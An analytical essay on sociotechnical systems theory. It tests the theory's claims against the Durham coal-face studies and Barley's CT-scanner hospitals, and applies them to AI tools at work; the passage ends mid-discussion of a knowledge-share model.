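# Sociotechnical systems theory and AI at work: how roles, tasks and algorithms change one another

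## The claim that work and its technology change together

Sociotechnical systems theory is a theory of how workplaces function, with advice on how to design them. Its central idea is that the social side of work (who does what, with whom, for what pay and standing) and the technical side (machines, software, procedures) depend on each other, so changing one also changes the other. Researchers at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London developed the theory from about 1950, starting in British coal mines. In *Socio-Technical Theory*, Abbas and Michael (2023) define it as an organizational theory in which a work system has a social and a technical subsystem, and the way to succeed is to optimize the two jointly.

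A work system is the people, tasks, tools and rules that together turn inputs into a product or service. In a pharmacy, the technical subsystem is the tools, software, methods and sequence of operations. It includes the shelves, the label printer, the program that flags dangerous drug combinations, and the order in which staff read, fill and check a prescription. The social subsystem is the workers' roles, relationships, pay rules, norms and standing. For example, the pharmacist signs off every bottle, the assistants count tablets, and a new assistant knows to ask a senior assistant before bothering the pharmacist.

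Counting tablets is a task, a piece of work that a pharmacy owner can assign to a person or a machine. A role is the wider set of tasks, responsibilities and expectations attached to a position. If the owner buys a machine that counts tablets, the formal change in task allocation, the division of tasks among people and machines, is small. But somebody has to load the machine and clear its jams, and whoever learns to do that may rise in the others' esteem. The assistants also used to notice strange doses while they counted, though nobody had written that into their role. The hand-off, the transfer of unfinished work from one person or machine to the next, changes too, because the pharmacist now receives bottles that no colleague has looked at.

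### The technological imperative and its critics

Mumford, in *Socio-Technical Design*, traces sociotechnical theory to the therapists, researchers and consultants who founded the Tavistock Institute in 1946 with a grant from the Rockefeller Foundation. They had helped psychologically injured soldiers return to civilian life and thought the same techniques could improve industrial work. Eric Trist was one of the founders. Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the Institute, revisited his old colliery in South Yorkshire and reported that small groups there swapped jobs and shifts and needed hardly any supervision. Fred Emery, who first came from Australia on sabbatical, later supplied much of the formal theory.

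Sociotechnical theorists were arguing against a way of designing work that Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, calls the "technological imperative". Engineers settled the machinery, then drew up whatever organization it seemed to require, and people had to fit in. Employers ignored the harm to workers, or assumed that they could make up for it with better conditions and, later, friendlier management. Trist doubted that this worked. At the Glacier Metal Company, progressive personnel policies and far-reaching changes in labor relations did not close the split at the bottom of the hierarchy, and Trist thought this was because nobody had changed the jobs themselves. An interview in PERSONALquarterly (2020) describes implementers who still design work in a similar way, asking what a technology can do and then giving people whatever tasks remain, a "left over" approach.

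Trist at first said that economic performance and job satisfaction both depended on how well the technical and social subsystems fit together. Emery recast this as joint optimization. The technical subsystem obeys the laws of nature, while the social subsystem consists of people with their own purposes, and neither can produce anything without the other. Emery concluded that optimizing either one alone gives a worse result for the whole.

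Some invented figures for the pharmacy, in prescriptions filled per hour, show what has to be true for this to matter:

| | Old roles | New roles |
|---|---|---|
| No counting machine | 40 | 36 |
| Counting machine | 37 | 55 |

If the pharmacy adds the machine but keeps the old roles, output falls because the assistants have to wait for the machine and the pharmacist has more to check. Changing the roles without adding the machine also lowers output, because the assistants now advise customers while the tablets still need counting. An owner who tried the changes one at a time would therefore reject both and never reach an output of 55. The argument would be much weaker if output with the machine alone were 45 instead of 37. The owner could then buy the machine, see some benefit, rearrange the roles later and reach 55 without designing the two together.

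The best result from jointly optimizing roles and machines can never be worse than the best result from changing the machines alone, because joint optimization includes the option of leaving roles as they are. This follows from logic alone. Joint optimization becomes an empirical claim only when someone adds that the improvement is large enough to justify the effort of redesign, and that real designers, with limited time and knowledge, can find the better combination.

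### Responsible autonomy and three of Cherns's principles

The Tavistock researchers favored a social design in which teams had responsible autonomy, meaning authority to run a whole task and accountability for the result. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues use the phrase for mining teams whose members had several skills, moved between jobs and shared their pay equally. Accountability matters as much as freedom because a group that answers only for its own step can finish it in a way that leaves problems for the next group. Trist and colleagues used the term "made work" for the extra work that one person or group creates for another by the way it does its own task.

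In 1976 Albert Cherns, an associate of the Institute, summarized the tradition in nine design principles. Three of them are specific enough to check in a particular workplace.

One of Cherns's design principles is minimal critical specification, which holds that designers should specify only what is essential. In practice, this often means giving a group clear objectives and letting it decide how to meet them. STS Roundtable's *Our Evolving Heritage of STSD* explains that this keeps options open for future job-holders and for events the designers did not foresee. A pharmacy chain that follows the principle would require a qualified person to check each AI-suggested label but let each branch decide who does the check and when.

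Another principle concerns errors, which Cherns calls "variances", meaning departures from an expected standard. If people cannot eliminate a variance, they should control it as close as possible to where it arises. Mumford explains that the group that meets the problem should solve it, not the group's supervisors. If the labeling software keeps misreading one doctor's abbreviations, the assistants who notice should be able to correct it themselves, so a rule that they must file a ticket with head office would break the principle.

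Support congruence means matching rewards to the way work is organized. *The Principles of Sociotechnical Design*, a short summary of Cherns's paper, states that reward and support systems must reinforce the behavior the design intends. An owner who wants assistants to help one another but pays each by the bottle violates this principle. Rewards include more than money. Emery's list of what people need from a job includes recognition, which is the credit, esteem and reward a worker receives for a contribution. An AI tool can disrupt recognition by making it unclear whose contribution a piece of work was.

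The remaining six principles call for participation in the design process, a surplus of skills within the group, sensible boundaries between groups, sending information first to those who must act on it, good jobs as an aim of design, and accepting that design never ends. The same summary notes that Cherns gave efficiency and reliability, not morality, as the reasons for moving control and discretion towards the people doing the work. The principles can therefore be tested against evidence, at least in part, even though Cherns phrased them as instructions.

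### What would count against the theory

Writers in this tradition often run together three claims that can fail separately.

The interdependence claim is that a change in the technical subsystem changes roles and relationships, whether or not anyone planned it, and that changes in roles and relationships also change the technical subsystem. Before the war, Trist had seen technology change work in the jute mills of Dundee, where new spinning methods put some people out of work, left the rest with less skilled jobs and gave managers more control over them.

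Stated only as "both sides change", the claim is almost impossible to refute. If roles shift after an AI tool arrives, the claim looks right. It also looks right if staff ignore the tool or find ways around it, because the social side has then shaped the technical side. If nothing visible happens, a defender can answer that the shift was slight or has yet to come. Recent papers have the same problem. *Human-Centered AI Maturity Model (HCAI-MM)* (2025) says that digital and AI tools frequently reshape work dynamics, "sometimes in subtle ways", which specifies neither the size nor the direction of the change. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (2025) uses the theory as a "lens" and draws on the idea that technology and organizational practice continually constitute each other. A lens is reasonable in a case study, since it helps the researcher decide where to look, but no finding could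 show it to be wrong. Trist also gave an explanation that is hard to test. When mining authorities shut down two of his early projects, one of his explanations was unconscious "envious attacks" on the innovators, and it is hard to think what evidence could have counted against that.

The claim that work and its technology change together becomes testable when researchers predict a specific change in advance, with a direction, a deadline and a comparison. For example, they might predict that within six months of getting an AI tool that answers questions about drugs, junior assistants will consult the pharmacist less often than juniors in similar branches without it. The claim fails in that workplace if staff use the tool every day but their tasks, pay, standing and the people they turn to for help remain the same as in the comparison branches. The test requires daily use because a tool that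 nobody opens can't show whether the claim is true.

Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, offers a version of the claim that predicts the direction of change. Handing tasks to AI can reduce what people do, but it can also create new sub-tasks for them. Many of these are what this field calls integration work, which means fitting an AI system's output into the daily work of the people around it. Researchers can test the prediction by counting the hours that users and their colleagues spend checking, correcting and explaining before and after a tool is introduced. If those hours do not rise for either group, the prediction is wrong.

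The choice claim is that people can organize work in different ways around the same technology, and that the results differ. Its rival is technological determinism, the view that a given technology determines how work is organized. Determinism had support in the 1950s and 1960s, when several British studies linked types of technology to types of organization and many readers concluded that organizations had no choice. Trist replied that this technological imperative "could be disobeyed", and one of his examples was the Calico Mills in Ahmedabad, India. In 1953 A. K. Rice of the Tavistock suggested to workers there, through an interpreter, that a group of people could take charge of a group of looms. They returned the next day with their own scheme, and by Trist's account the results surpassed expectations. Years later the automatic loomsheds still worked this way, while the non-automatic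 ones had drifted back to conventional methods after training lapsed and new middle managers took over. The case only partly supports the choice claim. One mill could run its looms in two ways, but the sheds that kept the group system had different machines from the sheds that lost it, so the technology may have affected which form of organization survived.

For AI, Hirsch-Kreinsen (2026), in *The Challenge of Socio-Technical Work Design*, describes a choice between digital systems that issue strict instructions, narrowing what workers do and lowering the skill they need, and systems that assist workers and help them learn on the job. The same scheduling program could advise a team that draws up its own rota, or it could be used for algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers. Herrmann describes ten ways to organize the use of AI that predicts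 when machines will need maintenance, and concludes that no single arrangement is best in every case. These ten patterns, drawn from two case studies, are good evidence that alternatives exist but weaker evidence that their results differ, because Herrmann presents them as possible variations and not as a measured comparison. If the choice claim is right, two workplaces with the same AI tool and different roles will differ in output, errors or the quality of jobs. The claim would fail if results were the same however work was organized, or if every workplace that adopted the tool ended up with the same organization.

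Hirsch-Kreinsen objects that the approach is "overly voluntaristic" because it focuses on the work process and overlooks outside conditions that limit what anyone in the workplace can choose. This objection mainly questions who holds the choice, rather than whether there is one. When Trist asked the leader of the Ahmedabad textile union why other mills had not copied the Calico scheme, the leader replied that their owners did not want to share power.

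The most ambitious claim, joint design, is that designing both subsystems together gives better performance and better jobs than designing either alone. *From Replacement to Orchestration* (2026) applies it to corporate research departments that adopt AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human input. According to the paper, putting such agents into rigid existing structures "amplifies coordination friction" and leads to the paralysis seen in most failed AI pilots. This prediction is testable because coordination can be measured. However, failed pilots alone cannot test it, because if successful pilots also left their organizations unchanged, the lack of change does not explain the failures.

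A fair test would follow the pharmacy table and compare workplaces that add only the tool, change only the jobs, do both or do neither. The claim fails on output if adding the tool to unchanged jobs raises output as much as the combined redesign does, and the same test applies to job quality. It may well fail on one and hold on the other. Among general statements of the theory, *What To Do When You Cant Have It All* comes closest to a test. It made the dependencies between social and technical features explicit enough to build into software, and the resulting theory separated higher-performing from lower-performing manufacturers. Most versions of the theory have not got that far, but the difference could also arise because successful firms have the money and patience to organize themselves well.

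On the whole, joint design did not spread, though competition ought to have spread it if it performs better. Mumford judged that few of the companies that tried it in the 1970s had any long-term success. In Norway, employers and unions backed four large field experiments, three of which lasted, but Trist concedes that the expected spread through Norwegian industry never came. Sweden took up the idea instead, with at least 500 work-improvement projects by 1973. The slow diffusion suggests that good results are not enough for joint design to spread, but it does not prove that there were no real benefits where the new arrangements survived. Managers may turn down a profitable arrangement that reduces their control, and Danish experience suggested that such changes needed a financially healthy company that was not laying people off.

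### What AI adds, and whether the new rules predict anything

Much of this theory developed around equipment that did what its designers intended. Xu and Gao (2024), in *An intelligent sociotechnical systems (iSTS) framework*, compare AI with earlier computing. With earlier technology, only people learned, reasoned and decided; AI systems can now do some of each. Their output may be biased or unpredictable, and the technical subsystem keeps changing after installation. Unlike a tablet counter, a system that recommends whether to query the doctor about a prescription takes part in the pharmacist's judgment, and next year's version may give different recommendations. Herrmann's 2026 chapter borrows Steven Alter's definition of a work system, in which "human participants and/or machines" carry out the work. The "and/or" used to be a technicality, but with AI agents, whether to assign work to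 people, machines or both is a real staffing decision.

Xu and Gao also contend that traditional practice typically meant designing the social system around a fixed technical one. This is partly true of what the researchers did. In Ahmedabad, for example, they reorganized the workers without changing the looms. But it is a strange description of a school that began by attacking fixed technical designs.

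Xu and Gao's extended framework has nine principles. Joint optimization becomes "human-centered joint optimization", people lead the collaboration with AI and keep final authority over decisions, human and machine abilities complement each other, and people guide how both sides learn. The other four are adaptability, ethical design, explainable output, and design at every level from the single user to society. Most of this is advice to designers, so a workplace that ignored "maintain human authority" and prospered would not contradict it. The advice can be turned into a prediction, for instance that teams make fewer errors when a person has the final say than when the system does. That prediction might be false, particularly for tasks where the system is more accurate than the person who reviews it. Xu and Gao write that the principles still need to be validated. They also list how the social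 and AI subsystems will change each other over time as an open question, though it is the central one for a theory of mutual change.

Herrmann (2024), in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, makes more modest claims on a firmer empirical base. The paper revises eight rules of thumb that Herrmann and others had distilled from 17 earlier papers and checked against 306 problems in 13 real cases. Under these rules, among other things, people should be able to see how work is progressing and vary how they do it, and the effort a job demands should be in balance with what they get out of it. For AI, Herrmann adds that workers should know which of a colleague's contributions came from an AI system and should be able to interrupt an automated process temporarily without shutting it down. Only one of the 13 cases involved AI, and Herrmann calls the rules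 heuristics because in a fast-moving field they can have only "tentative validity". Designers can use them to decide what to look for, but not to predict what will happen in a workplace that breaks them, or how soon.

*Quality work in the future* (2025) proposes a "co-evolving" view of work and technology and treats the effect of AI on meaningful work as uncertain. This is honest, but it doesn't predict whether AI will make work more or less meaningful. Herrmann's 2026 chapter comes closer to a prediction. It suggests that careful organizational design around AI brings greater benefits to companies that strive more for continuous improvement and innovation. Along with the claims about new sub-tasks and coordination friction, this is one of the few testable claims in the literature of 2025 and 2026. Researchers could test it by comparing the gains from redesign in firms that keep changing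 their products with the gains in firms that do not.

Systems that change after installation also make the older claims harder to test. Testing the choice claim requires two workplaces with the same technology, but their technology may differ after a few months if the system adapts to its users or the vendor updates one workplace before the other. Researchers who run such a comparison for a year have to record which version each workplace used. Otherwise, they may mistake the effect of an update for an effect of how work is organized.

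## Two ways of organizing the same coal face in Durham

British coal mines in the 1950s had steadier technology, which made them useful for testing the choice claim. In Durham, in north-east England, the Tavistock researchers found two coal faces in the same seam, at neighboring pits, where miners used the same cutting technology but organized their work very differently. Trist and colleagues stress that both were ordinary production faces, and nobody had set them up as an experiment.

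### The longwall cycle

A longwall is a long, straight coal face that miners push forward a few feet at a time. Each Durham unit had two such faces, 80 yards long, on either side of a main tunnel or "gate". A conveyor along each face carried the coal to a larger conveyor, which fed the tubs that went up the shaft. The coal was only about two feet thick.

Miners got the coal out in a cycle of three shifts. On the first shift, cuttermen ran an electric machine along the face to cut away the bottom of the coal, scufflers cleared out the slot, and a driller prepared the face for the explosives that broke up the coal. On the second, fillers shoveled the coal onto the conveyor and propped up the roof as they cleared the face, while hewers dug out the coal at the head of the main gate with pneumatic picks. On the third, pullers moved the conveyor and the steel roof supports forward, and stonemen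 lengthened the gates. Filling had to be done on one of the two day shifts because the pit raised no coal at night.

Every hand-off in this cycle could go wrong. Fillers who ran out of time left coal on the face, and the pullers had to clear it before starting their own task. Crooked props or forgotten supports hindered whoever came next, usually several hours after the people responsible had gone home.

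Before mechanization, small groups ran the entire cycle themselves. Trist describes how longwall working replaced them with much larger numbers of miners, each with a single task, and left coordination to supervisors, who became coercive. Trist and Bamforth published an article on this in 1951, based on their work in South Yorkshire. *Sociotechnical Systems*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on the article, presents it as a study of how a technological change "tore apart the social structure" of the miners' work.

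The article left out the self-organizing groups that Bamforth had found on short faces in the same coalfield. The divisional board of the National Coal Board, the state body that ran the mines, objected to any mention of them. Board members said that such groups might succeed on short faces but could not work on longwalls, so publicity would raise hopes that nobody could meet. This was a form of technological determinism, and a single longwall face run by such a group was enough to disprove it. In Durham the researchers found groups of 40 to 50 miners running the three-shift longwall cycle by themselves, under an arrangement known locally as "composite" working.

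### Fourteen pay notes and one

The conventional face had 38 miners in 14 groups. Each group had its own pay note, the account from which its members drew their earnings, and was responsible for one task, usually on one face or in one gate. The composite face had 41 miners on a single pay note, and they split the earnings equally. They moved between tasks and shifts on a rota they drew up themselves. The average composite miner did 3.6 main tasks and worked with 5.5 different groups, while each conventional miner had one task and one group.

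| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Miners | 38 | 41 |
| Separately paid groups | 14 | 1 |
| Face time spent on work outside the cycle | 32% | 0.5% |
| Cycles behind schedule after the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Absence, as a share of possible shifts | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Weeks before the first lost cut | 12 | 65 |
| Output per miner per shift | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |
| Output as a share of estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

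A lost cut is a scheduled cycle that the team failed to complete. The conventional face went 12 weeks without one only because managers kept sending in extra workers, equal on average to 6 percent of the team each week. The composite face needed no extra workers in 65 weeks. When its miners finished a task, they went straight on to the next one in the cycle, and by the end of the filling shift they were ahead of schedule in 22 percent of cycles. A conventional group that finished early had to stop because the next task was somebody else's job.

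Raw output was about 51 percent higher on the composite face, but its coal was also thicker, averaging 26 inches against 21, although with more stone in it. Trist and colleagues therefore estimated what each face could have produced at full efficiency: 5.6 tons per miner on the composite face and 4.5 on the conventional one. The conventional estimate includes an allowance for the pit's less effective haulage, the system that carried coal away. Measured against these estimates, the composite advantage falls to about 22 percent. Without the haulage allowance, the conventional face reached only 67 percent of its potential, and the composite advantage is about 42 percent. The composite face performed better in both calculations, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on the allowance.

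The absence figures need a similar correction. Conventional miners missed 20.0 percent of shifts, against 8.2 percent on the composite face. They missed 4.3 percent without giving a reason, against 0.4 percent, and lost about twice as many shifts to accidents and to sickness. Trist and colleagues attribute the composite team's lower absence to relief from the worst jobs. Composite miners could take turns working under a bad roof, while a conventional group had to put up with it until conditions improved. But face workers across the whole composite pit missed only 12 percent of shifts, so much of the gap between the two teams may come from differences between the pits rather than from how the teams worked.

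### How the conventional face made work

The conventional miners made one another's work harder, though not out of laziness. Cuttermen were paid by the yard, so they focused on distance and didn't worry about leaving coal that a filler would have to dig out. Fillers, who were paid by the ton, gave little thought to how the position of their props would affect the pullers. The pullers left old supports lying where the cutting machine had to pass.

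Work outside the cycle took up 32 percent of the time spent at the face. Trist and colleagues judged that 7 percentage points of this were unavoidable and the other 25 could have been avoided. Pullers spent the most time on such work, at 62 percent. The fillers left an average of 11 percent of the coal on the face, and clearing it accounted for 43 percent of the pullers' extra work.

The pullers saw the extra work as an imposition but did not object, because management paid them for it. No group lost money by making work for another, so none had a reason to stop. Trist and colleagues describe relations between the groups as both competitive and collusive. Fourteen groups were bargaining over one budget, and making work for one another let each group earn more without openly attacking the others. The miners were largely unaware that they were doing this.

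The problems also made each other worse. When the cycle fell behind, managers took workers off repairs to help it catch up. The haulage then deteriorated, and conveyor breakages and shortages of tubs interrupted the fillers, who left more coal behind.

On the composite face, a fixed payment covered an agreed range of side jobs, so nobody earned more by creating extra work. Up to 42 percent of possible earnings depended on output, which gave all 41 miners a reason to finish the cycle. They left the face clear and the props in a straight line for the next shift, and many of them knew from experience what it was like to arrive and find a mess.

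The difference between 32 percent and 0.5 percent may still be exaggerated. Cuttermen, scufflers and the driller spent 45 percent of their time outside the cycle largely because their main tasks did not fill a shift. This is a drawback of tying people to one task, but it is not quite the same as cleaning up after a careless colleague. Bookkeeping may also have contributed to the difference. On the conventional face each extra job had a price, so somebody had to record it, whereas the composite agreement paid for many such jobs in advance.

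### What happened to the supervisors

The composite miners took over part of their supervisors' work, and this changed jobs at every level above them. On the conventional face, the deputies (first-line supervisors) spent most of their time dealing with breakdowns and arguing with the groups about what needed doing and what it was worth. The price list had 170 items on the conventional face and seven on the composite face, where the miners coordinated the cycle themselves.

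Several deputies on the composite face felt that their jobs had vanished. All but the most rigid found a new one managing the link between the face and the rest of the mine, making sure that supplies arrived and coal could leave. They also had more time for safety. One of the three overmen, who each ran a shift, was no longer needed. The other two could use the night shift for maintenance, as the mine's planners had intended, instead of for catching up on late cycles. The colliery manager remarked, "I don't know that I have these faces in my pit," and the undermanager turned to other seams.

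These changes support the interdependence claim by showing that the social subsystem affects the technical one, a direction researchers study less often. The haulage equipment was in better repair because the miners had changed their roles and pay. The changes also help explain why managers were wary. Negotiations over composite working lasted a year and might have collapsed without support from higher management. Elsewhere in the same manager's pit, a team failed to become self-regulating and took up a great deal of the manager's time.

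Managers at the conventional pit had recommended their face to the researchers as a normal, well-established operation, and at first they did not believe that its organization could be the problem. They said that some of the pit's faces were near the end of their lives and that a new group of faces would do better. When the researchers visited the new faces some months later, there were fewer outside interruptions, but the fillers were still leaving coal behind, though less of it and less often. This suggests that the pattern did not depend on one worn-out face.

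### Was it the pay?

Trist and colleagues acknowledged that they compared only one face of each kind. They expected the better conventional faces to outperform the weaker composite ones, and claimed to have established the direction of the difference but not its size. That is a fair reading of the output figures, but it is less clear which feature of composite working produced the difference, because the composite miners had a different pay system, more skills, freedom to change tasks and authority over their rota at the same time. They had also chosen their teammates, so the team may have attracted more able or more willing miners.

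Kelly argued in a 1978 article that sociotechnical theory's successes owed much to pay incentives and harder work, and that autonomy was secondary to economic aims in its schemes. Kelly's doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, *Job redesign* (1979), extended the argument to job redesign in general. For all but a minority of employees, Kelly attributed better performance to pay, control, the elimination of labor and improved methods rather than to more satisfying work. Redesign also harmed workers in some ways, through more intense labor and lost jobs. Kelly tested this explanation against published and new cases and found that it explained more than the established theories did, but conceded that it had methodological and conceptual shortcomings.

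Much of this fits Durham. Pay changed along with organization, and the composite face needed fewer overmen and no reinforcements. However, the conventional miners had incentives too. The composite agreement changed what miners were paid for, from yards cut or tons filled to progress on the face as a whole. Kelly could count this as an effect of pay, and Trist could count it as good social design, of the kind Cherns later called support congruence. A mine manager would want to know whether a new pay system alone would have been enough. This can't be determined from the Durham comparison, because it had no face where single-task groups shared one pay note or where a self-regulating team kept separate pay notes.

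In the East Midlands coalfield, an area manager, W. V. Sheppard, developed a system of continuous mining in which groups of 20 to 25 miners did every job on a shift for the same day wage, with no bonus. Trist reports that productivity and satisfaction were consistently high, which is hard to explain by payment for output. The layout was also new, so the case does not isolate the effect of autonomy. Later, the regional union negotiated special pay for operators of new equipment, and other classes of worker then received bonuses. The groups broke up, and the conventional system returned within a year or two. Equal pay seems to have done more here to hold the groups together than to make people work harder.

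The Durham records also support Kelly's point about harder work. As the composite faces advanced, the coal got thinner and the stone thicker. Management ordered a deeper undercut to keep production up, and fillers ended up handling 17.5 tons each per shift. The bonus counted only coal, so in an example from Trist and colleagues, a miner who moved 12 tons earned a bonus on only the 8 that were coal. Responsible autonomy was limited because the miners could decide who did each job but not how much there was to do. However, only one miner left the composite faces in two years, which would be surprising if the system's main effect had been to wear people out.

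### Two composite faces under one agreement

Trist and colleagues also replied to the objection about pay by comparing the composite face in the table above with another composite face next to it. Both faces had the same machinery, haulage, pay agreement and seam conditions, and their teams had indistinguishable qualifications and experience. Both teams shared their earnings equally and carried on with the next task when they finished one. They differed in how far they rotated. On the neighbouring face, most miners kept to a main task and a regular workplace. On the face in the table, two groups of 20 swapped between filling and the pulling and stonework shift every fortnight, and individuals moved freely between workplaces.

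The team that rotated more extracted 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal in each of four periods of about five months, a difference of only 20 to 30 tons a week. Trist and colleagues argue that the difference was too regular to be chance. But because all four comparisons involved the same two teams, they show that one team consistently did better without showing that rotation was the reason.

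The absence records are more persuasive, because the difference grew when the theory predicts it should. In the last period, when the load rose sharply, one-day absences doubled on the face with fixed jobs but did not change significantly on the face with rotation. Miners with fixed jobs felt personally responsible for their part of the cycle. If they inherited a delay, they tried to clear all of it before the shift ended, however tired they were. The rotating miners had worked every shift and knew what each could manage, so they were content to make up a delay over two or three shifts.

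They rotated jobs, but when conditions were at their worst, they kept the most critical jobs for their most experienced members and never sent substitutes to places where the roof was bad. No designer had written these rules for them, which makes this a good example of what minimal critical specification is supposed to allow.

Pay cannot explain the differences between these two teams, so Kelly's objection does not account for all of the Durham results. But the teams differed by only 2 to 3 points, while the conventional and composite faces differed by 17. Both composite teams already had several skills, shared pay and authority over their own work, so comparing them measures only the benefit of rotating more. Most of the 17-point gap could still be due to pay. The choice claim holds either way, because pay is part of how work is organized. The results offer much less support for giving groups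 more autonomy without changing their pay.

### What other workplaces add

Even two coal faces of each kind would be a small sample, and researchers have since tried to pool results from many workplaces. In 1982 William Pasmore and colleagues reviewed 134 sociotechnical experiments, most of which reported success. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because companies and consultants have little reason to write up their failures, and a count of successes does not show how large the gains were.

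Beekun's meta-analysis, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Sociotechnical Interventions* (1989), combined the results of 17 studies. Productivity rose more where workers formed fully autonomous groups than where the groups had partial autonomy or none. It also rose more where the change included higher monetary incentives. The first finding fits Trist's account and the second fits Kelly's. They do not settle the argument over Durham, because autonomy and higher incentives may well have occurred together, and 17 studies are too few to separate their effects with much confidence.

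Beekun examined how productivity varied with the length of the intervention and rejected some people's suspicion that the gains were a Hawthorne effect, a temporary improvement caused by the attention of being studied. The Durham case supports this conclusion, since attention from researchers is unlikely to keep a coal face on schedule for 65 weeks.

Beekun's most awkward result for the tradition is that productivity improved less, and "escape behavior" (withdrawal from work, such as absence) fell less, when an intervention changed both the social system and the technology than when it changed the social system alone. The Durham comparison could not test the claim that designing the two together produces the largest gains, because both faces had the same machinery. Beekun's comparison comes closer to a test, and at face value it counts against the claim. Anyone who defends the claim has to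 explain this result, though there are possible explanations. New equipment disrupts production while people learn to use it, and the workplaces that bought it may have had different problems to begin with. Changing both systems at once is also not the same as designing them to fit each other.

### The end of group working

The Tavistock researchers sent their Durham report to the National Coal Board in 1958. The Board did not dispute the results, but it was closing uneconomic pits and did not want to disturb its relationship with the union by introducing anything new. It needed the union's cooperation for a national agreement on power loading, the use of machines that cut coal and load it on to the conveyor in one operation. The Durham miners' union forwarded the report to its national executive, but the Tavistock never received a reply. Hugh Murray, one of the Durham researchers, later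 found quite a few composite agreements from the mid-1950s in the archives of other coalfields, which the people who signed them had seen simply as wage settlements.

An American mine that tried autonomous groups in the 1970s had similar trouble. Its first autonomous section improved productivity and safety. When the mine added a second, several experienced miners withdrew their applications at the last moment, and inexperienced recruits took their places at the top rate of pay. Miners outside the two sections resented this, the union split over it, and the plan to extend the system to the whole mine failed.

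In Britain, power loading removed much of the work that the old teams had shared. The national agreement also gave deputies more responsibility for production and for deciding where people worked, roughly the reverse of what had happened on the composite face. By the late 1960s, Murray found specialized roles, high absenteeism and little cohesion at some of the most mechanized faces, where managers assigned miners to jobs all over the pit. Attempts to train them in several skills had little success.

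Even so, groups in many pits kept a good deal of control over their work through these changes in pay and machinery. One reason was that managers could not easily see the work underground. On the conventional Durham face, the undermanager was three ranks away from the coal and could not control the cycle directly. Automation removed much of that distance. In the late 1970s engineers were developing MINOS, a computer system for running collieries. One component reported progress at the face, and others tracked the performance and condition of the machines. Later systems used fiber-optic cable to bring data from the whole mine, above and below ground, into a single control system. Once managers could follow the work as it happened, the groups lost the autonomy that had survived earlier changes.

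Monitoring of British miners intensified, but management never gained complete control, according to *Miners' identity and the changing face of the labour process*. Miners still thought of themselves as autonomous workers and believed that the new technology could not replace them at the coal face. They used that position to resist some of the control that came with the technology.

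## Scanners and AI readers in radiology departments

Barley (1986), in *Technology as an occasion for structuring*, describes how two Massachusetts hospitals developed different ways of working with their new CT (computed tomography) scanners, which use X-rays and a computer to produce cross-sectional images of soft tissue. The Tavistock researchers could not watch such a difference develop in Durham, because they arrived after the miners had settled into their two ways of working. Barley started observing months before the scanners arrived, according to a Talking About Organizations podcast episode, and continued for almost nine months after they came into use. Because the hospitals were similar and so were the machines, this is the clearest test of the choice claim, that people can organize work differently around the same technology and get different results.

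Technologists operate imaging machines, and radiologists are the doctors who interpret the images. With older X-ray equipment, the two kinds of knowledge were easy to keep separate. In *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation*, a later analysis of Barley's observations, Black, Carlile and Repenning (2004) explain that CT blurred the boundary because making a useful scan required some idea of what disease would look like on it.

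### Two hospitals, one kind of scanner

Barley called the hospitals Suburban and Urban. They staffed their new units differently, and both later brought in radiologists who had never worked with CT.

| | Suburban | Urban |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists with CT experience at the start | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Technologists with CT experience at the start | 2 of 4 | 0 of 8 |
| Day the new radiologists arrived | 21 | 105 |
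| Radiologists with CT experience after that | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Relations at the end | Radiologists in their office, technologists running scans alone | Both at the scanner, asking each other for help |

At Suburban, the first radiologist explained to the technologists why one way of scanning would show a disease better than another, and they learned some of what to look for. By the end of the third week, the radiologist and technologists were solving problems together. Then inexperienced radiologists arrived, and the technologists knew more about CT than their superiors did. The technologists tried to teach them without appearing to. Sometimes a radiologist asked a technologist whether a scan showed disease, which made both of them anxious. The radiologists began blaming technologists for faults in the equipment, then withdrew to their office and looked only at finished scans, while the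 technologists made the routine decisions without them.

Urban's radiologists usually gave orders without explaining them, sometimes contradicted their own instructions, and often took over the controls. The technologists decided that the orders were arbitrary and kept asking what to do next, which convinced the radiologists that the technologists were not trying to learn. After four weeks the radiologists stayed in their office to make the technologists more independent. The technologists followed them there with questions, which the radiologists answered with derision, and two weeks later the radiologists returned to the scanner.

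Relations improved only after day 105, when the four technologists whom the doctors considered least competent had left the unit and the new radiologists, who asked for help openly, had joined it. So inexperienced radiologists worsened relations between the two occupations at Suburban but improved them at Urban. When radiologists stayed in their office, technologists gained more control at Suburban but not at Urban.

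Barley measured radiologists' control as the percentage of operational decisions (decisions about how to run a scan) that they made, and plotted it over time. At Suburban, radiologists made most of these decisions at first, but technologists took over a large share after the staffing change. At Urban, the radiologists' share stayed high until the inexperienced radiologists arrived, and even then a radiologist remained in the room. Barley concluded that the two departments had decentralized at different rates and gone through different numbers of phases.

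That conclusion depends on the statistics. Hunter (2010), in *Same technology, different outcome?*, re-analyzed the data with methods better suited to percentages, which cannot go below 0 or above 100. Hunter transformed the percentages first, fitted a curve instead of Barley's straight line, and used fewer variables to mark off separate phases. The departments then no longer differed in how fast they decentralized or in the number of phases. This considerably weakens Barley's numerical case, but not his observation that the two occupations worked side by side in one department and avoided each other in another. Hunter also recommended that researchers say in advance what will count as a different outcome, which is a good rule for any test of the choice claim.

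Even without the disputed rates, the evidence from the hospitals supports the claim that results differ, at least for working relationships, because the two hospitals used the same kind of scanner but had different ones. It is less clear whether anyone chose those relationships. Urban's radiologists tried to establish a different one but failed because their technologists had not yet learned enough to work alone. Barley's data did not cover the quality of the diagnoses, so nobody can tell which arrangement served patients better.

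### How a head start in knowledge grows

Black and colleagues built a model to explain why the hospitals kept diverging. It tracks the share of CT procedures that each occupation knows how to perform. Technologists carry out every procedure they know, and radiologists carry out those that only they know. For procedures that neither group knows, the radiologists' share depends on their relative knowledge:

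Radiologists' share of new procedures = (R / (1 + R))², where R is radiologists' knowledge divided by technologists' knowledge.

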